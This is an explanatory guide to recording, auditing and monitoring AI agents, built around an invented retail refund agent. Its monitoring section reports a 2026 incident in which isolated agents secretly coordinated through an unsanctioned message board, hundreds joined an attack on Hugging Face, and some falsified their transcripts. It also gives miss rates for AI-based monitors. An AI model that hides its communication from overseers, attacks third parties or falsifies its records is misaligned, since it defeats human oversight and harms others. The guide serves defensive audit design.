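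Whether to combine capture points depends mostly on what the agent can do. If it only reads public product information, code inside the agent software is probably enough. If it moves money, deletes data or writes to customers, the retailer should add the log of the tool that carries out the action. A gateway becomes worthwhile once several agents, or agents from several builders, share the same tools.

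For the refund agent, I expect a sensible retailer to combine the agent's traces with the payment company's ledger and the approval system's log. The retailer needs shared values to match records across these sources, so the example record includes the order number, the one-time key and the payment company's refund number. Every extra copy of these records also contains customers' data and needs protection.

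### OpenTelemetry's conventions and their status

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI define common names for these events and fields. The retailer's queries for "all tool calls by this agent" should therefore, in principle, still work if it changes monitoring products or buys a second agent from another builder.

In the April 2026 text of the conventions, the only fields that a run's span must always include are the type of operation and the provider's name. The agent's version and the conversation's identifier are required only when they are available. A builder could therefore follow the conventions and still leave out much of what the example record contains.

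OpenTelemetry also moved the conventions to a separate repository in June 2026 so that they could change on their own schedule, Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a guide from the software vendor TrueFoundry. According to Ecosyste.ms' *OpenTelemetry GenAI Semantic Conventions*, the new repository covers AI clients, the Model Context Protocol and provider-specific conventions. The conventions have "Development" status, and the repository had made no official release by 21 August. The old address now holds only OpenTelemetry's *Moved*, a notice that the project no longer maintains the page there, so a framework that cited the old page as its list of fields would now be citing that notice.

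The changes are often improvements. Greptime lists conventions for the Model Context Protocol in version 1.39, and a rule in version 1.41 that the span for a tool call must include the tool's name. Without the name, an auditor could not tell the 12,000 refund calls from the agent's other tool calls. The practical course is to use the conventions, record which version the agent follows, define the retailer's requirements in plain words ("the approver's employee number"), and keep a separate table that maps them to current field names.

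### One identifier from call to call

Suppose the refund agent passes the question about damaged goods to a policy sub-agent on another server. The two programs record their own spans, and nothing connects them unless the first program sends an identifier along with its request. The World Wide Web Consortium's Trace Context standard defines a format for this. For the example record, the value might be:

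`00-0af7651916cd43dd8448eb211c80319c-00f067aa0ba902b7-01`

The value has four parts:

- `00` is the version of the format.
- The 32-character string identifies the whole trace and stays the same from start to finish.
- The 16-character string identifies the span that made this particular request.
- `01` means that the caller may have recorded the trace; `00` would mean it did not.

The sub-agent's software reads the value, keeps the trace identifier and creates a new span with its own identifier and the caller's span as its parent. If the sub-agent then calls a document search, it sends the same trace identifier with its own span identifier in the third position. Monitoring software can later collect all spans with that trace identifier and arrange them by parent, which puts the search under the sub-agent and the sub-agent under the refund agent.

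Each program in the chain has to use the same identifier. If the sub-agent ignores the identifier, it starts a new trace, and the refund agent's record ends with an unexplained answer. Any program that has seen the identifier can copy it, so proof of the sender's identity has to come from credentials.

### Tracing in the Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol now fixes the names of the keys that carry this value in a tool call. The project's announcement describes a trace that starts in the application, follows the call into the tool server and on to whatever that server calls, and appears as a single tree. Most other keys in the same part of the request carry a prefix. According to the proposal behind the change, developers might add a prefix to the trace keys too if the names weren't fixed, and a program that looked for `traceparent` would then miss the value.

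Both this description and Duraphe's criticism that the protocol lacks built-in standards for tracing and logging are fair, though they seem to conflict. Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026), part of the specification, sets rules for the format of the values only "when present". It doesn't require an agent to send them or a tool server to record anything on receiving them, so a builder could meet the specification in full without producing a trace.

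Several other features that an auditor might hope to rely on are weaker than they look:

- **Names of agents.** A client should send its name and version with each request, but the Model Context Protocol does not verify them and advises against using them for security decisions. Any program could call itself `refund_agent`.
- **Sessions.** Servers used to be able to issue a session identifier that later requests had to repeat, so a reviewer could group calls by session. The July release removed it. A server that needs continuity can issue its own reference, such as a basket number, and the model passes it back as an ordinary argument.
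- **Request numbers.** Each request has an identifier, but it only has to differ from those of the sender's other unanswered requests. The same number can return an hour later on a different refund.
- **Log messages.** Under Model Context Protocol's *Logging* (2026), a server may send log messages only if the request asks for them, and even then it doesn't have to. The project has deprecated the feature and recommends OpenTelemetry for structured records.

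The new release also changed what happens when a connection breaks. According to the Model Context Protocol change list, the agent loses the response in progress and must send the call again under a new request number. If the payment company had already accepted the €340 refund, the records would contain two calls with different numbers, and the customer might receive €680. The one-time key in the example record prevents the second payment if the payment company refuses to process the same key twice. A reviewer can also use the key to see that the two calls were for one refund.

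Records can miss approvals in a similar way. A tool server can respond to a call by asking for confirmation, and the agent then repeats the call with the answer attached. In the Model Context Protocol announcement's example, the request is "Delete 3 files?" and the answer is yes or no. A retailer that used this mechanism for refunds would have to record both calls and add the approver's identity itself.

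### How records go missing, and the signs

**Sampling.** Companies often keep only a share of their traces to save money. This works well for estimating average response time but can easily miss rare events. Suppose the retailer keeps 10% of runs at random, and in one month six refunds above €250 go out without approval. The chance that the sample contains none of them, leaving the retailer with no record of a violation that month, is 0.9⁶, or about 53%.

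Software often decides at the start of a run whether to keep its trace. For several kinds of span, OpenTelemetry lists the fields that should be available then to guide the decision: the operation, the provider, the model requested, and the server's address and port. None of these fields distinguishes a €340 refund from a question about delivery times. Deciding when the run ends is better, because the software can then keep every run that contains a refund, an error or a blocked attempt. However, the software has to hold unfinished runs, and a run that waits overnight for approval may outlast the holding period. The retailer's traces take up only 3 gigabytes a month, so it should keep them all.

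The clearest sign of sampling is a count that doesn't match an outside record. At a 10% sampling rate, the traces would contain about 1,200 refund calls, compared with 12,000 refunds in the payment company's ledger. Another sign is that a rare type of event, such as a rejected approval, never appears.

Trace links can break because a sub-agent uses an old library, a gateway removes unrecognised data, or a developer has given the trace key a different name. A broken link can split one run into two traces, and a reviewer who saw only the second might wrongly conclude that a refund had no approval. The total number of events may not change, so an alert for missing data may not fire. The number of traces would change, though. If every run split in two, the retailer would have 40,000 traces a month averaging 7.5 events each, instead of 20,000 averaging 15. Other signs are spans whose parent doesn't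 exist and refund calls with no customer message at the start of the trace. These signs are worth checking for after every software update.

**Unrecorded channels** are the hardest to notice, since the existing records can look complete without them. In July 2026, OpenAI ran a cybersecurity evaluation with tens of thousands of agents that it intended to keep isolated from one another. Researchers from Redwood Research and METR, which evaluates AI models, later investigated it. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents used an unsanctioned message board to send over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

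The investigators had about 1,300 transcripts of individual runs as well as the messages, although their data still missed a small fraction of the activity. Even with these records, a reviewer who read one transcript at a time, assuming that each agent worked alone, could easily have missed the scale of what the agents were doing together.

Several signs can point to such a channel. An agent may use information that appears in none of its recorded inputs, or separate runs may adopt the same unusual plan at about the same time. Network traffic or storage may grow with no matching tool calls. For the retailer, one sign would be order notes that keep changing when no employee has the order open.

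Someone still has to follow up on alerts. OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings before the Hugging Face breach, according to its own technical report, as described in Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A security monitoring tool had alerted the company on 27 June, two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began.

The same incident is a reason to capture important actions outside the agent's software. METR found that agents had falsified parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. A retailer that had only the agent's own traces would have nothing to check them against. The payment company's ledger can serve as that check because the refund agent cannot edit it.

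## Keeping records attributable, intact and private

The payment company's ledger can show that €340 left the retailer's account and which credentials the agent used. An auditor would also want to know who authorised the refund, and whether anyone has edited the retailer's traces since the software wrote them. Those traces contain customers' names, addresses and complaints, so the retailer has to restrict who reads them while still giving the auditor enough information for the audit.

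### Shared accounts

Suppose the refund agent, a subscriptions agent and six customer service employees all issue refunds through one account, `svc-payments`, and €900 goes to a stranger's card. The ledger records only the account name, so any of the eight could have sent it. If the refund agent's traces contain no call for that refund, either someone else sent the money or the agent's recording failed, and the auditor can't tell which. The retailer also can't block the sender without blocking the other seven.

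NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August 2026, reports that people commonly give agents their personal or company credentials, and warns that this creates gaps in accountability. Static API keys add to the problem because any person or program that obtains a key can use it, so the key doesn't prove identity. NIST wants every agent to have its own identifier, credentials and permissions, bound to the user or system that operates it. The post draws on comments on a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). In October, NIST published a follow-up, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

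Running an agent under one employee's login is arguably worse than running it under a shared account. The record looks complete because it names someone, but that employee may not have understood or agreed to what the agent did.

Separate identities also matter when no single agent breaks a rule. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* gives the example of a bank with an information barrier between an agent that advises on deals and an agent that trades. If the advisory agent reads data on a pending deal, then passes a task to the trading agent, restricted information can cross the barrier even though both agents stayed within their permissions. If both used one account, a reviewer would see only a single user and could not tell that the task had crossed the barrier.

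The retailer must also decide what an identity refers to. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, points out that technical standards have not always distinguished a piece of software from one running copy of it. An auditor of the refund agent needs to identify both, because a fault in version 3.2 affects every copy, while a customer who tricks the agent affects one run. The retailer's inventory already lists a responsible person for each agent, and *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of standards, cites an industry group's advice to record an owner for every identity issued.

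### Who authorised the refund

A separate account identifies the agent that acted, but not the person whose authority it used. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) contrasts impersonation, in which an agent appears to outside services as the user, with delegation. Under delegation, the access token (the digital pass the agent presents) names both the user who gave the authority and the agent using it.

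The same idea extends to sub-agents. Suppose the retailer divides the coffee-machine refund among three agents: the refund agent decides the case, a payments sub-agent chooses how to pay, and a card sub-agent beneath it sends the request. The retailer would then keep these records, all invented:

| Record | Time | From | To | Authority or action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | 10:41:52 | Employee 2207 | `refund_agent` | May refund up to €340 on order 581204; expires 11:00 |
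| D2 | 10:41:58 | `refund_agent` | `payments_agent` | Same refund, to the original card only; expires 10:50 |
| D3 | 10:42:03 | `payments_agent` | `card_agent` | One payment of €340 with key `r-581204-1`; expires 10:45 |
| A1 | 10:42:07 | `card_agent` | Payment company | Sends €340; the company accepts it as refund 90417733 |

Each record also contains the identifier of the one before it. The auditor starts with refund 90417733 in the ledger, finds A1 and works back to D1. At each step, the auditor checks that the giver held the authority at that moment and passed on no more than it had, and that the grant had not expired. At D1, the auditor also checks that employee 2207 was on the list of refunds supervisors that day. Without D2 and D3, the retailer would have an approval addressed to one agent and a payment by another, with no record connecting them.

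Nobody approves a €40 refund individually, so its records lead back to a standing grant of authority. For example, the head of customer service might have authorised the refund agent to pay up to €250 per order until 31 December. The head of customer service is then the person who authorised the €40 refund, and should be aware of that.

These records resemble those proposed by Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026) in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. Their design forbids agents to remove or reorder the earlier names in the chain. It also records every change in permissions, so an auditor can reconstruct what `card_agent` was allowed to do at 10:42. The draft has no formal standing. In July 2026 the IETF declined a request for a session on the subject, *Agent Use of Delegation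 and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)* (Kühlewind, 2026), although Flanagan lists one at its later San Francisco meeting.

An administrator could still invent D1 after the event, but signatures make this harder. South, Marro and colleagues (2025) propose in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* that the person sign a delegation token that refers to two other tokens, one identifying the person and the other the agent. An outside service can then verify that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the person granted the permission. If only employee 2207 holds the signing key, the IT department cannot create the approval later. Under another IETF draft, the signed receipt would also be published to an append-only log before the agent starts.

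The signature should cover the payment details. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, which ties the user's signed authorisation to the contents of one transaction, so an approval for €340 would not match a request for €3,400. The paper's own protocol also reserves each amount against a total limit before payment. With a limit of €250 per order, it would stop an agent from splitting a larger refund into smaller unapproved ones.

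South and colleagues argue that permissions written in everyday language are not reliable enough on their own, because people and models interpret terms such as "sensitive data" differently. A permission for "up to €340 on order 581204" gives an auditor a specific limit to check a €340 refund against, which "reasonable refunds" does not.

Delegation records are harder to check from outside the retailer. According to the IETF draft *Cross-Org Agent Delegation* (2026), often only the issuer's own policy prevents a later grant from exceeding an earlier one, and an outsider cannot verify this limit from the authority it receives. The payment company would therefore have to trust the retailer to ensure that D3 grants no more authority than D1.

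Withdrawing authority is also complicated when agents share a sub-agent. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a scheme that revokes one delegation and leaves the shared agent working as long as it has authority from another source. If `card_agent` also serves the subscriptions agent, it would keep making payments after the refund agent lost its authority, so the auditor would need to see which grant each payment used.

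Even a perfect chain can't prove that employee 2207 considered the request before pressing "approve". NIST warns that people start to approve by reflex when they receive too many requests.

### Detecting altered records

A hash function turns data of any length into a short value of fixed length. The same data always gives the same value, and with a good function nobody has a practical way to find two inputs that share one. In a hash chain, each record's hash also depends on the hash before it:

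`h_i = H(h_(i-1) || r_i)`

Here `r_i` is record number i, `H` is the hash function, `||` means "written one after the other", and `h_0` is a fixed starting value.

You can check this by hand with a toy function. Let `H` be the remainder after division by 97, let `h_0` be 00, and let the three records be refunds of €120, €340 and €45, each written with three digits. Nobody approved the €340 refund, and to hide this, someone changes it to €240, which is below the approval limit.

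| | Original | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| `h_1` | 00120 → 23 | 00120 → 23 |
| `h_2` | 23340 → 60 | 23240 → 57 |
| `h_3` | 60045 → 02 | 57045 → 09 |

An auditor who recalculates the second hash gets 57, but the log has 60. If the culprit also replaces the 60 with 57, the auditor gets 09 for the third hash, but the log has 02. To hide the change, the culprit has to replace every hash from the altered record to the end of the log.

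The toy function is far too weak for real use. A change to €243 would also give 60, so the auditor would not notice it. SHA-256, a standard hash function, has 2²⁵⁶ possible values instead of 97.

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Soei*, built a log of this kind for coding agents and ran it on 45 real sessions containing 102,233 raw records. The log uses SHA-256 and writes every event in one fixed layout, because even an extra space would change the hash. The prototype detected tampering and verified about 126,000 events a second. At that speed, verifying the refund agent's 300,000 monthly events would take less than three seconds, so processing time is no reason to leave out the chain.

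### What the chain cannot prove

A chain protects false records as well as true ones, including records that are false by accident. In Khan and Kumar's sessions, 40 of 3,548 requested file changes (1.1%) never succeeded, so a log that counted requests as completed changes would have been intact but wrong. At the same rate, the retailer's log would list about 130 refunds a month that no customer received.

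Kühlewind and Birkholz propose that the tool or service record each request as it arrives, instead of relying on the agent's report. They also allow for attestation, which is evidence of what software produced the record and how it was configured at the time. Attestation can reveal that someone replaced the recording program, but not that the correct program received the wrong order number.

A hash chain also doesn't prove that the log is complete. If the software never recorded a refund, the chain has no hash for it and no visible gap. If someone deletes the newest records, the remaining ones still verify. An auditor can find unrecorded refunds by comparing the log with the payment company's ledger.

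The holder of the log can also rebuild it. If the retailer changes €340 to €240 and recalculates both later hashes, the chain of 23, 57 and 09 is consistent. An auditor can check a month's log in seconds, and the retailer can rewrite it about as quickly because both use the same calculation.

Giving someone else a copy of the latest hash solves this problem. Suppose the retailer had sent 02 to its auditor on the evening of the refund, and the auditor had stored it with the date. A rebuilt chain would give 09 at the same position, so the auditor would know that someone had changed a record at or before that point. The copy would also show if someone had deleted a record written before the copy was made. The auditor could not recover the original amount from the hash, but earlier copies that still match would narrow down when the altered record was written.

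The retailer can still rewrite whatever it recorded after the last copy, which is up to about 10,000 events with daily copies and about 400 with hourly ones. A SHA-256 hash is 32 bytes, so a year of hourly copies takes roughly 280 kilobytes. Hourly copies therefore seem worthwhile for any agent that moves money.

The copy is useful only if its holder is independent, because a contractor who administers both the log and the copy could change both. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend a transparency log, an append-only register that issues a receipt for each entry and prevents the retailer from showing different histories to two auditors. They suggest using more than one register in case one is compromised.

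### How much detail to keep, and for how long

If the retailer stores 4 kilobytes per event, its 300,000 monthly events take up 1.2 gigabytes. Storing the full text of messages, retrieved documents and tool responses might raise the average to 50 kilobytes per event, for a total of 15 gigabytes a month or 180 gigabytes a year. Khan and Kumar's log was 20% of the size of the raw transcripts. At that ratio, the 15 gigabytes a month would shrink to 3, or 10 kilobytes per event.

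| What the retailer keeps | Monthly size | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fields such as time, amount, approver and policy version | 1.2 GB | Whether approval came first; the total refunded per order; which agent and version acted | What the customer wrote; what the agent replied |
| The same fields, plus a hash of each text | About 10 MB more | Whether a message that someone produces later is the one the agent handled | The content of any text that nobody has kept |
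| Full content | 15 GB | Whether a message tricked the agent; whether a reply disclosed another customer's address | Why the model decided as it did |

An investigator can tell from the recorded fields alone whether an employee approved the €340, but needs the customer's message to investigate a €40 goodwill refund that the customer obtained by inventing a delay.

The retailer could therefore keep fields for longer than content. If it kept full records for three months and only the fields for another 21 months, it would hold about 70 gigabytes at any time, compared with 360 gigabytes if it kept everything for two years. Neither amount is large, so privacy will usually be a stronger reason to delete content than saving storage. European law also sets minimum periods for some logs.

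Very short retention periods lose more than one might expect. In Khan and Kumar's data, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours, and a tool that could replay only two mebibytes of history would have missed 48% of the transcript data. When one session reused another's work, the median gap was 8.8 days, so a one-week limit would have deleted the earlier record in at least half of those cases. Refund runs are much shorter, but customers may complain about them months later.

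### Protecting customers' data

A log with full content contains the data that the agent's rules protect, and sometimes credentials that could be used to misuse it. Khan and Kumar found strings that looked like credentials in 1,326 raw records from 16 of the 45 sessions. If the retailer's log contained the payment credentials, anyone who read it could issue refunds as `svc-refund-agent`, so the agent's separate account would no longer show who had acted.

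The software filters each record before storing it. By default it leaves out messages, prompts, commands and tool output, then replaces anything that looks like a credential with a labelled placeholder. The resulting log contained none of the omitted text and nothing that matched a credential pattern. Pattern matching would miss a password that looks like an ordinary word, so leaving out the text probably provides more protection than scanning for credentials.

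The retailer has four main options, which it can combine:

| Measure | What the retailer does | What it costs the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Redaction | Replaces names, addresses and card numbers before storage | Nobody can restore the original, even for a serious complaint |
| Hashes of content | Keeps a hash and discards the text | The auditor can confirm a copy that someone supplies, but has nothing to read otherwise |
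| Separate encrypted storage | Keeps the full text under a separate key and logs each time someone opens it | The auditor waits for access, depends on the key holder, and has a second log to check |
| Short retention | Deletes the text after, say, 90 days | A complaint in the fourth month leaves only the fields |

Redaction can hide the breach that the retailer is looking for. If the agent emails one customer's address to another, and the software replaces every address with "[address]", the record looks harmless. Numbered labels solve this by showing the reviewer that the agent read "[address 17]" from one customer's file and sent it to a different customer. The software must give the same address the same number every time, which also lets a reader follow one person through the log.

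Hashes protect short values poorly. A six-digit order number has only a million possible values, and a laptop can hash them all within seconds and find the match. The retailer can prevent this by adding a secret random value, called a salt, to each text before hashing it, as long as it stores the salts separately from the hashes.

Deletion can also conflict with the hash chain. If the chain covers a customer's message directly, the auditor cannot verify that record after the retailer deletes the message. The retailer can avoid this by having the chain cover only a salted hash of the message. It can then delete both the message and the salt, and the auditor can still verify every record. The retailer has to choose this design before it starts recording.

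For the refund agent, a reasonable policy would be to always remove credentials and card numbers, since no audit question requires them, and to keep the fields and salted hashes in the main log. The full text would stay in encrypted storage for 90 days, or until any dispute ends. An auditor could then read recent cases in full and still verify approvals in older ones.

### Employees in the record

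The log also covers the retailer's staff. It shows when employee 2207 approved each refund, how long the decision took and how often the employee refused one. The retailer needs these figures to check whether people approve refunds without reading them. A manager could use the same figures to rank staff by speed, which would encourage that behaviour. The retailer should write down in advance who may see the figures and for what purpose.

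Routine checks can identify each reviewer by a code, with the list matching codes to names held outside the team's management. This gives only modest protection in a small team. If three supervisors share the work, anyone with the staff rota can probably tell which code belongs to whom.

Other companies need even less information. Flanagan notes that a service can establish that an agent has authority without learning who granted it. The payment company needs proof that the retailer authorised the refund, but it doesn't need the employee's number. South and colleagues describe credentials that disclose only selected facts, so the proof could show that a refunds supervisor approved the payment, while the retailer would keep the supervisor's name for its auditor.

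Employees who use agents for their own tasks may reveal more than those who approve refunds. Flanagan gives the example of a person who asks an agent to find a flight that suits a medical condition and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. If that person used a company agent, the employer would hold the record. Managers should not be able to read the text of their own staff's requests, and an investigator who needs to read it should have to give a reason and have their access logged.

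Detailed records can also protect employees. If the approval screen showed €34 and the agent sent €340, a copy of that screen may be the employee's only defence. The retailer should store the copy with the approval and let the employee see it.

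## Turning records into detection and review

Reading all 20,000 of the refund agent's monthly runs at five minutes each would take about 1,700 hours, which is full-time work for ten people. The retailer therefore needs monitors, which are rules, statistical tests or AI models that go through the records and flag some for a person to review. What a flag proves depends on the kind of monitor, and the retailer will probably need several kinds.

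### Rules on single actions

The simplest monitor applies a fixed rule to one event at a time. For the refund agent, it might flag any refund to a card other than the one used for the purchase. Such a flag is strong evidence because, if the record is accurate, the agent broke the rule, and anyone who applies the rule to the same record will get the same answer.

Checking some rules requires only the agent's registered details. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* suggests storing a hash of the agent's definition at registration and comparing it with the running version at the start of each task. The software can then stop an unregistered version before it does anything.

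A rule on single actions can't take account of what happened earlier, so it would miss a €340 refund split into two of €170.

### Rules on a sequence of actions

In an example from *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, an agent prepares a report by reading a customer database and financial records, collecting competitors' prices from the web, and emailing the result outside the company. The agent has permission for every step, but the email may break the company's policy because of what the agent read beforehand.

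The paper's answer is to write each policy as a function of the whole sequence:

`π_j(A, P_i, s*, Σ) → [0, 1]`

The output is the probability that the agent's next action would violate policy j. It depends on four inputs:

- `A` is the agent, with registered details such as its owner and purpose.
- `P_i` is the path so far, meaning every completed step with its type, input and output.
- `s*` is the action that the agent proposes to take next.
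- `Σ` is information that the organisation keeps across all its agents, such as which of them have read restricted data.

Ordinary access control is a special case that uses only `A` and the type of `s*`. The output is 0 if the agent may take that type of action and 1 otherwise.

The split refund shows why the other inputs matter. Suppose a customer receives €170 for the coffee machine on Monday, and on Tuesday, in a new run, the agent proposes another €170. Tuesday's path contains no earlier refund, so `P_i` doesn't help. The retailer has to keep each order's running total in `Σ` and write the policy like this:

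`π_limit = 1 if (already refunded + proposed refund) > €250 and no approval covers the total; otherwise 0`

The total would be €340, so the output is 1 and the software can hold the payment.

One of the paper's sample policies requires only that a human approval appear somewhere in the path before an external action. An employee's approval of a €12 delivery charge would satisfy that policy even if the action involved a different order or amount, so the retailer should also check that both match.

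Policies can also give scores between 0 and 1. The paper's policy against data leaks assigns each data source a sensitivity level. When an agent proposes to send something outside, the score is the highest level it has read divided by the top of the scale. If a home address has level 3 out of 4, every email the agent proposes to send outside after reading one scores at least 0.75. This scoring would suit the report-writing agent, but the refund agent routinely reads customers' addresses before writing to them, so most of its ordinary replies would score 0.75. For the refund agent, a yes-or-no rule that compares the data's owner with the recipient would be more useful.

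To combine policies, the paper calculates the probability that the action violates at least one of them:

`v_i = 1 − ∏(1 − π_j)`

Two policies with scores of 0.75 and 0.2 give a combined score of 1 − (0.25 × 0.8) = 0.8. But ten policies that each score 0.1 give 0.65, so the software might block an action that no single policy would have blocked. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which they often aren't.

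A bigger problem is that nobody yet has enough labelled runs to show that a score of 0.7 means a 70% chance of a violation. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments. Its example implementation comes from Kyvvu, a company that employs some of its authors, and uses the scores to indicate severity.

The case for yes-or-no rules on sequences still holds. According to the paper, they should cover most of what organisations need. They take little computation because the software can keep a few running values, such as whether an approval has occurred, instead of rereading the whole path at each step. The paper also requires every policy to give the same output for the same inputs. An auditor can then reproduce any decision if the retailer has kept the inputs and the policy version in force at the time.

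The software can apply these policies before each action or afterwards, from the logs. Only a check beforehand can prevent a violation, but that may not be possible when the agent belongs to another company that supplies logs but no way to interrupt it. Even where the retailer can interrupt the agent, the paper recommends that a new policy only flag actions at first, so that staff can see how many legitimate refunds it would have stopped.

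### Departures from a baseline

A statistical monitor compares the agent's recent behaviour with its usual behaviour. The refund agent handles about 667 runs a day and issues about 400 refunds. If the number of runs stayed constant and customers' requests were independent of one another, the daily number of refunds would vary by chance but stay between about 375 and 425 on 19 days out of 20. A day with 480 refunds would therefore be worth reviewing.

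It would not prove that the agent had broken a rule, though, and a daily count of refunds would not reveal rare violations. Ten a month is about one every three days, too few to stand out in the total.

A rolling baseline can miss slow changes in behaviour. If the retailer compares each day with the previous 30 days, a refund rate that rises by half a percentage point a month may never cause an alert, even though it would go from 60% to 66% in a year. The retailer should also compare each day with a fixed period, such as the month after staff last reviewed and accepted the agent's behaviour.

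### AI models that read transcripts

Checking some rules requires judgement. A reviewer might need to decide whether the policy on damaged goods covered a customer's complaint, or whether the agent's reply was misleading. An AI model can read the transcripts and answer such questions for far more runs than people could review.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a monitor of this kind. Claude Code is the company's coding agent. In auto mode, a separate model reviews the agent's riskier actions, such as commands that delete files, before they run. The model first gives a quick one-word answer and is set to block when in doubt. If that answer is to block, the model examines the same material again and reasons through the case before deciding.

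The monitor let through 17% of the real dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. In most of the misses that staff examined, the model had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had consented. For example, it might take approval of one action as approval of a similar one later. The refund agent's monitor could make the same mistake with a supervisor's approval, but a fixed rule that compares order numbers and amounts would not. It makes sense to use fixed rules wherever the records allow and the AI model for the rest.

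When an AI monitor flags a run, someone still has to review the run to establish what happened. The monitor may also produce a different result if it checks the same run again. The retailer should therefore store the monitor's version, its instructions and the explanation it produced for each flag.

Reading records closely can be expensive. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), which discusses what outside evaluators can examine inside AI companies, reports that the investigators of the Hugging Face attack planned two days on site and needed six. Their AI-assisted analysis of the transcripts and messages cost about $400,000 in model usage. A refund run is much shorter, but the retailer would still want a cheap check to decide which runs to read closely.

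OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists a similar sequence for the company's own agents: probes of the model's internal activations, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and, finally, a response by people. A retailer that rents its model would normally have no access to the activations, so it would have to start with the transcripts.

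### Human review

A human reviewer can consider context that no rule mentions, and someone with authority has to decide what to do about a violation. But people are less reliable reviewers than many policies assume.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, one of the usual permission requests was for a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). The testers refused six commands that auto mode would have allowed, so adding human review to auto mode would have raised the number of commands stopped from 937 to 943.

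The testers weren't risking their own code, and Anthropic was arguing for a change to its own product. Careful staff with real responsibility would probably do better than 13.6%. The decline during a session is harder to dismiss. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early on and about 5% after 50 or more requests. The retailer's reviewers could become just as inattentive if nearly everything they see is harmless.

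*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* concludes that human approval is useful only as part of a larger system that decides when to ask for approval and what to show the reviewer. For a large refund, for example, the system should show the reviewer the complaint, the policy passage and the order's earlier refunds. It should not request approval for every €10 refund.

### Why most flags are false

Suppose 10 of the 20,000 monthly runs contain a violation, and the retailer's monitor catches 90% of violations and wrongly flags 1% of the other runs. It flags 9 of the 10 violations and about 200 of the 19,990 runs without one, so only about 4% of the flags are actual violations. Reviewing all the flags takes about 17 hours a month at five minutes each.

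This is the base-rate problem. Violations are so rare that even a small error rate on ordinary runs produces far more false flags than real ones. For half the flags to be real, the monitor could wrongly flag only about 9 ordinary runs a month, or 0.045% of them.

A second check on the flagged runs helps a great deal. In Anthropic's tests, the quick check alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the real dangerous ones. With the careful check added, the figures were 0.4% and 17%. The careful check therefore removed about 95% of the false alarms, along with about 11% of the correct ones. If it did the same for the retailer, the month would look like this:

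| | One check | Two checks |
|---|---|---|
| Violations flagged, out of 10 | 9 | 8 |
| Ordinary runs flagged | 200 | 9 |
| Total flags | 209 | 17 |
| Share of flags that are real | 4% | Just under half |
| Review time | 17 hours | 1½ hours |

The retailer shouldn't expect exactly these results, because Anthropic's test involved code rather than refunds and included only 52 real dangerous actions. But the tradeoff is probably worthwhile, because a reviewer can read 17 flags properly but might well dismiss more than one real violation out of habit when faced with 209.

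The retailer could spend the 16 hours it saves on reading unflagged runs. That would cover about 190 runs, with roughly a 2% chance of including either of the two missed violations. Random reading can reveal common problems, but it is a poor way to estimate how many rare ones the monitor misses.

Fixed rules largely avoid the base-rate problem. A rule that flags refunds above €250 without a matching approval should produce almost no false alarms if the records are reliable.

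### Four measures

A company that calls its monitoring effective should be able to give figures for these measures:

| Measure | Definition | The retailer's figure (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate | Share of violations that the monitor flags | 9 of 10, or 90% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of runs without a violation that the monitor flags | 200 of 19,990, or 1% |
| Time to detection | Time from the violation to the flag | Monday 10:42 to Tuesday 02:00, or 15 hours 18 minutes |
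| Time to response | Time from the flag to an action that contains the harm | Tuesday 02:00 to 09:30, or 7 hours 30 minutes |

The 1% false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false, which is 96% here. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 1% rate to a customer whose reviewers will find that almost every flag is false.

The two times add up to almost 23 hours, during which the agent would issue about 380 more refunds. If a software update had disabled the limit check, any of them might be another violation.

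How soon a violation is reviewed also depends on when the review period starts. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, an earlier version of OpenAI's internal monitoring reviewed each interaction within 30 minutes of its completion. That is fast for a two-minute refund, but if a coding agent works for six hours, a violation in the fifth minute could go unreviewed for more than six hours. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* suggests that evaluators look at how staff handled past flags and whether the review came soon enough to prevent harm.

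OpenAI's system monitored tens of millions of runs over five months, and no real run triggered the highest severity level. This could mean that nothing so serious happened or that the monitor missed it. The number of flags can't show which, because nobody knows how many violations there were.

### How seeded tests work

In a seeded test, a tester places known violations in the system or its records and checks whether the monitoring catches them. Because the tester knows how many violations were placed and when, the retailer can calculate the detection rate and both times.

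The simpler method is to add an invented record to the monitor's input, such as one of a €340 refund with no approval. This tests the monitor and the people who review its flags, but not whether the agent's actions are recorded. To test recording as well, the tester has to make the agent's software carry out a real refund on a test order, using a card the retailer owns. If no flag appears, the tester can check whether the event reached the trace.

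A reasonable test for the refund agent would go as follows:

1. The tester takes violations from the retailer's list of harms, including some that need several steps, such as the split refund.
2. The tester builds each case from an ordinary run and changes as little as possible, so that it doesn't stand out for irrelevant reasons.
3. The tester adds similar cases that break no rule, such as a €340 refund with a valid approval, to see whether the monitor flags them too.
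4. The cases go in at random times, including nights and weekends, and the reviewers don't know which they are.
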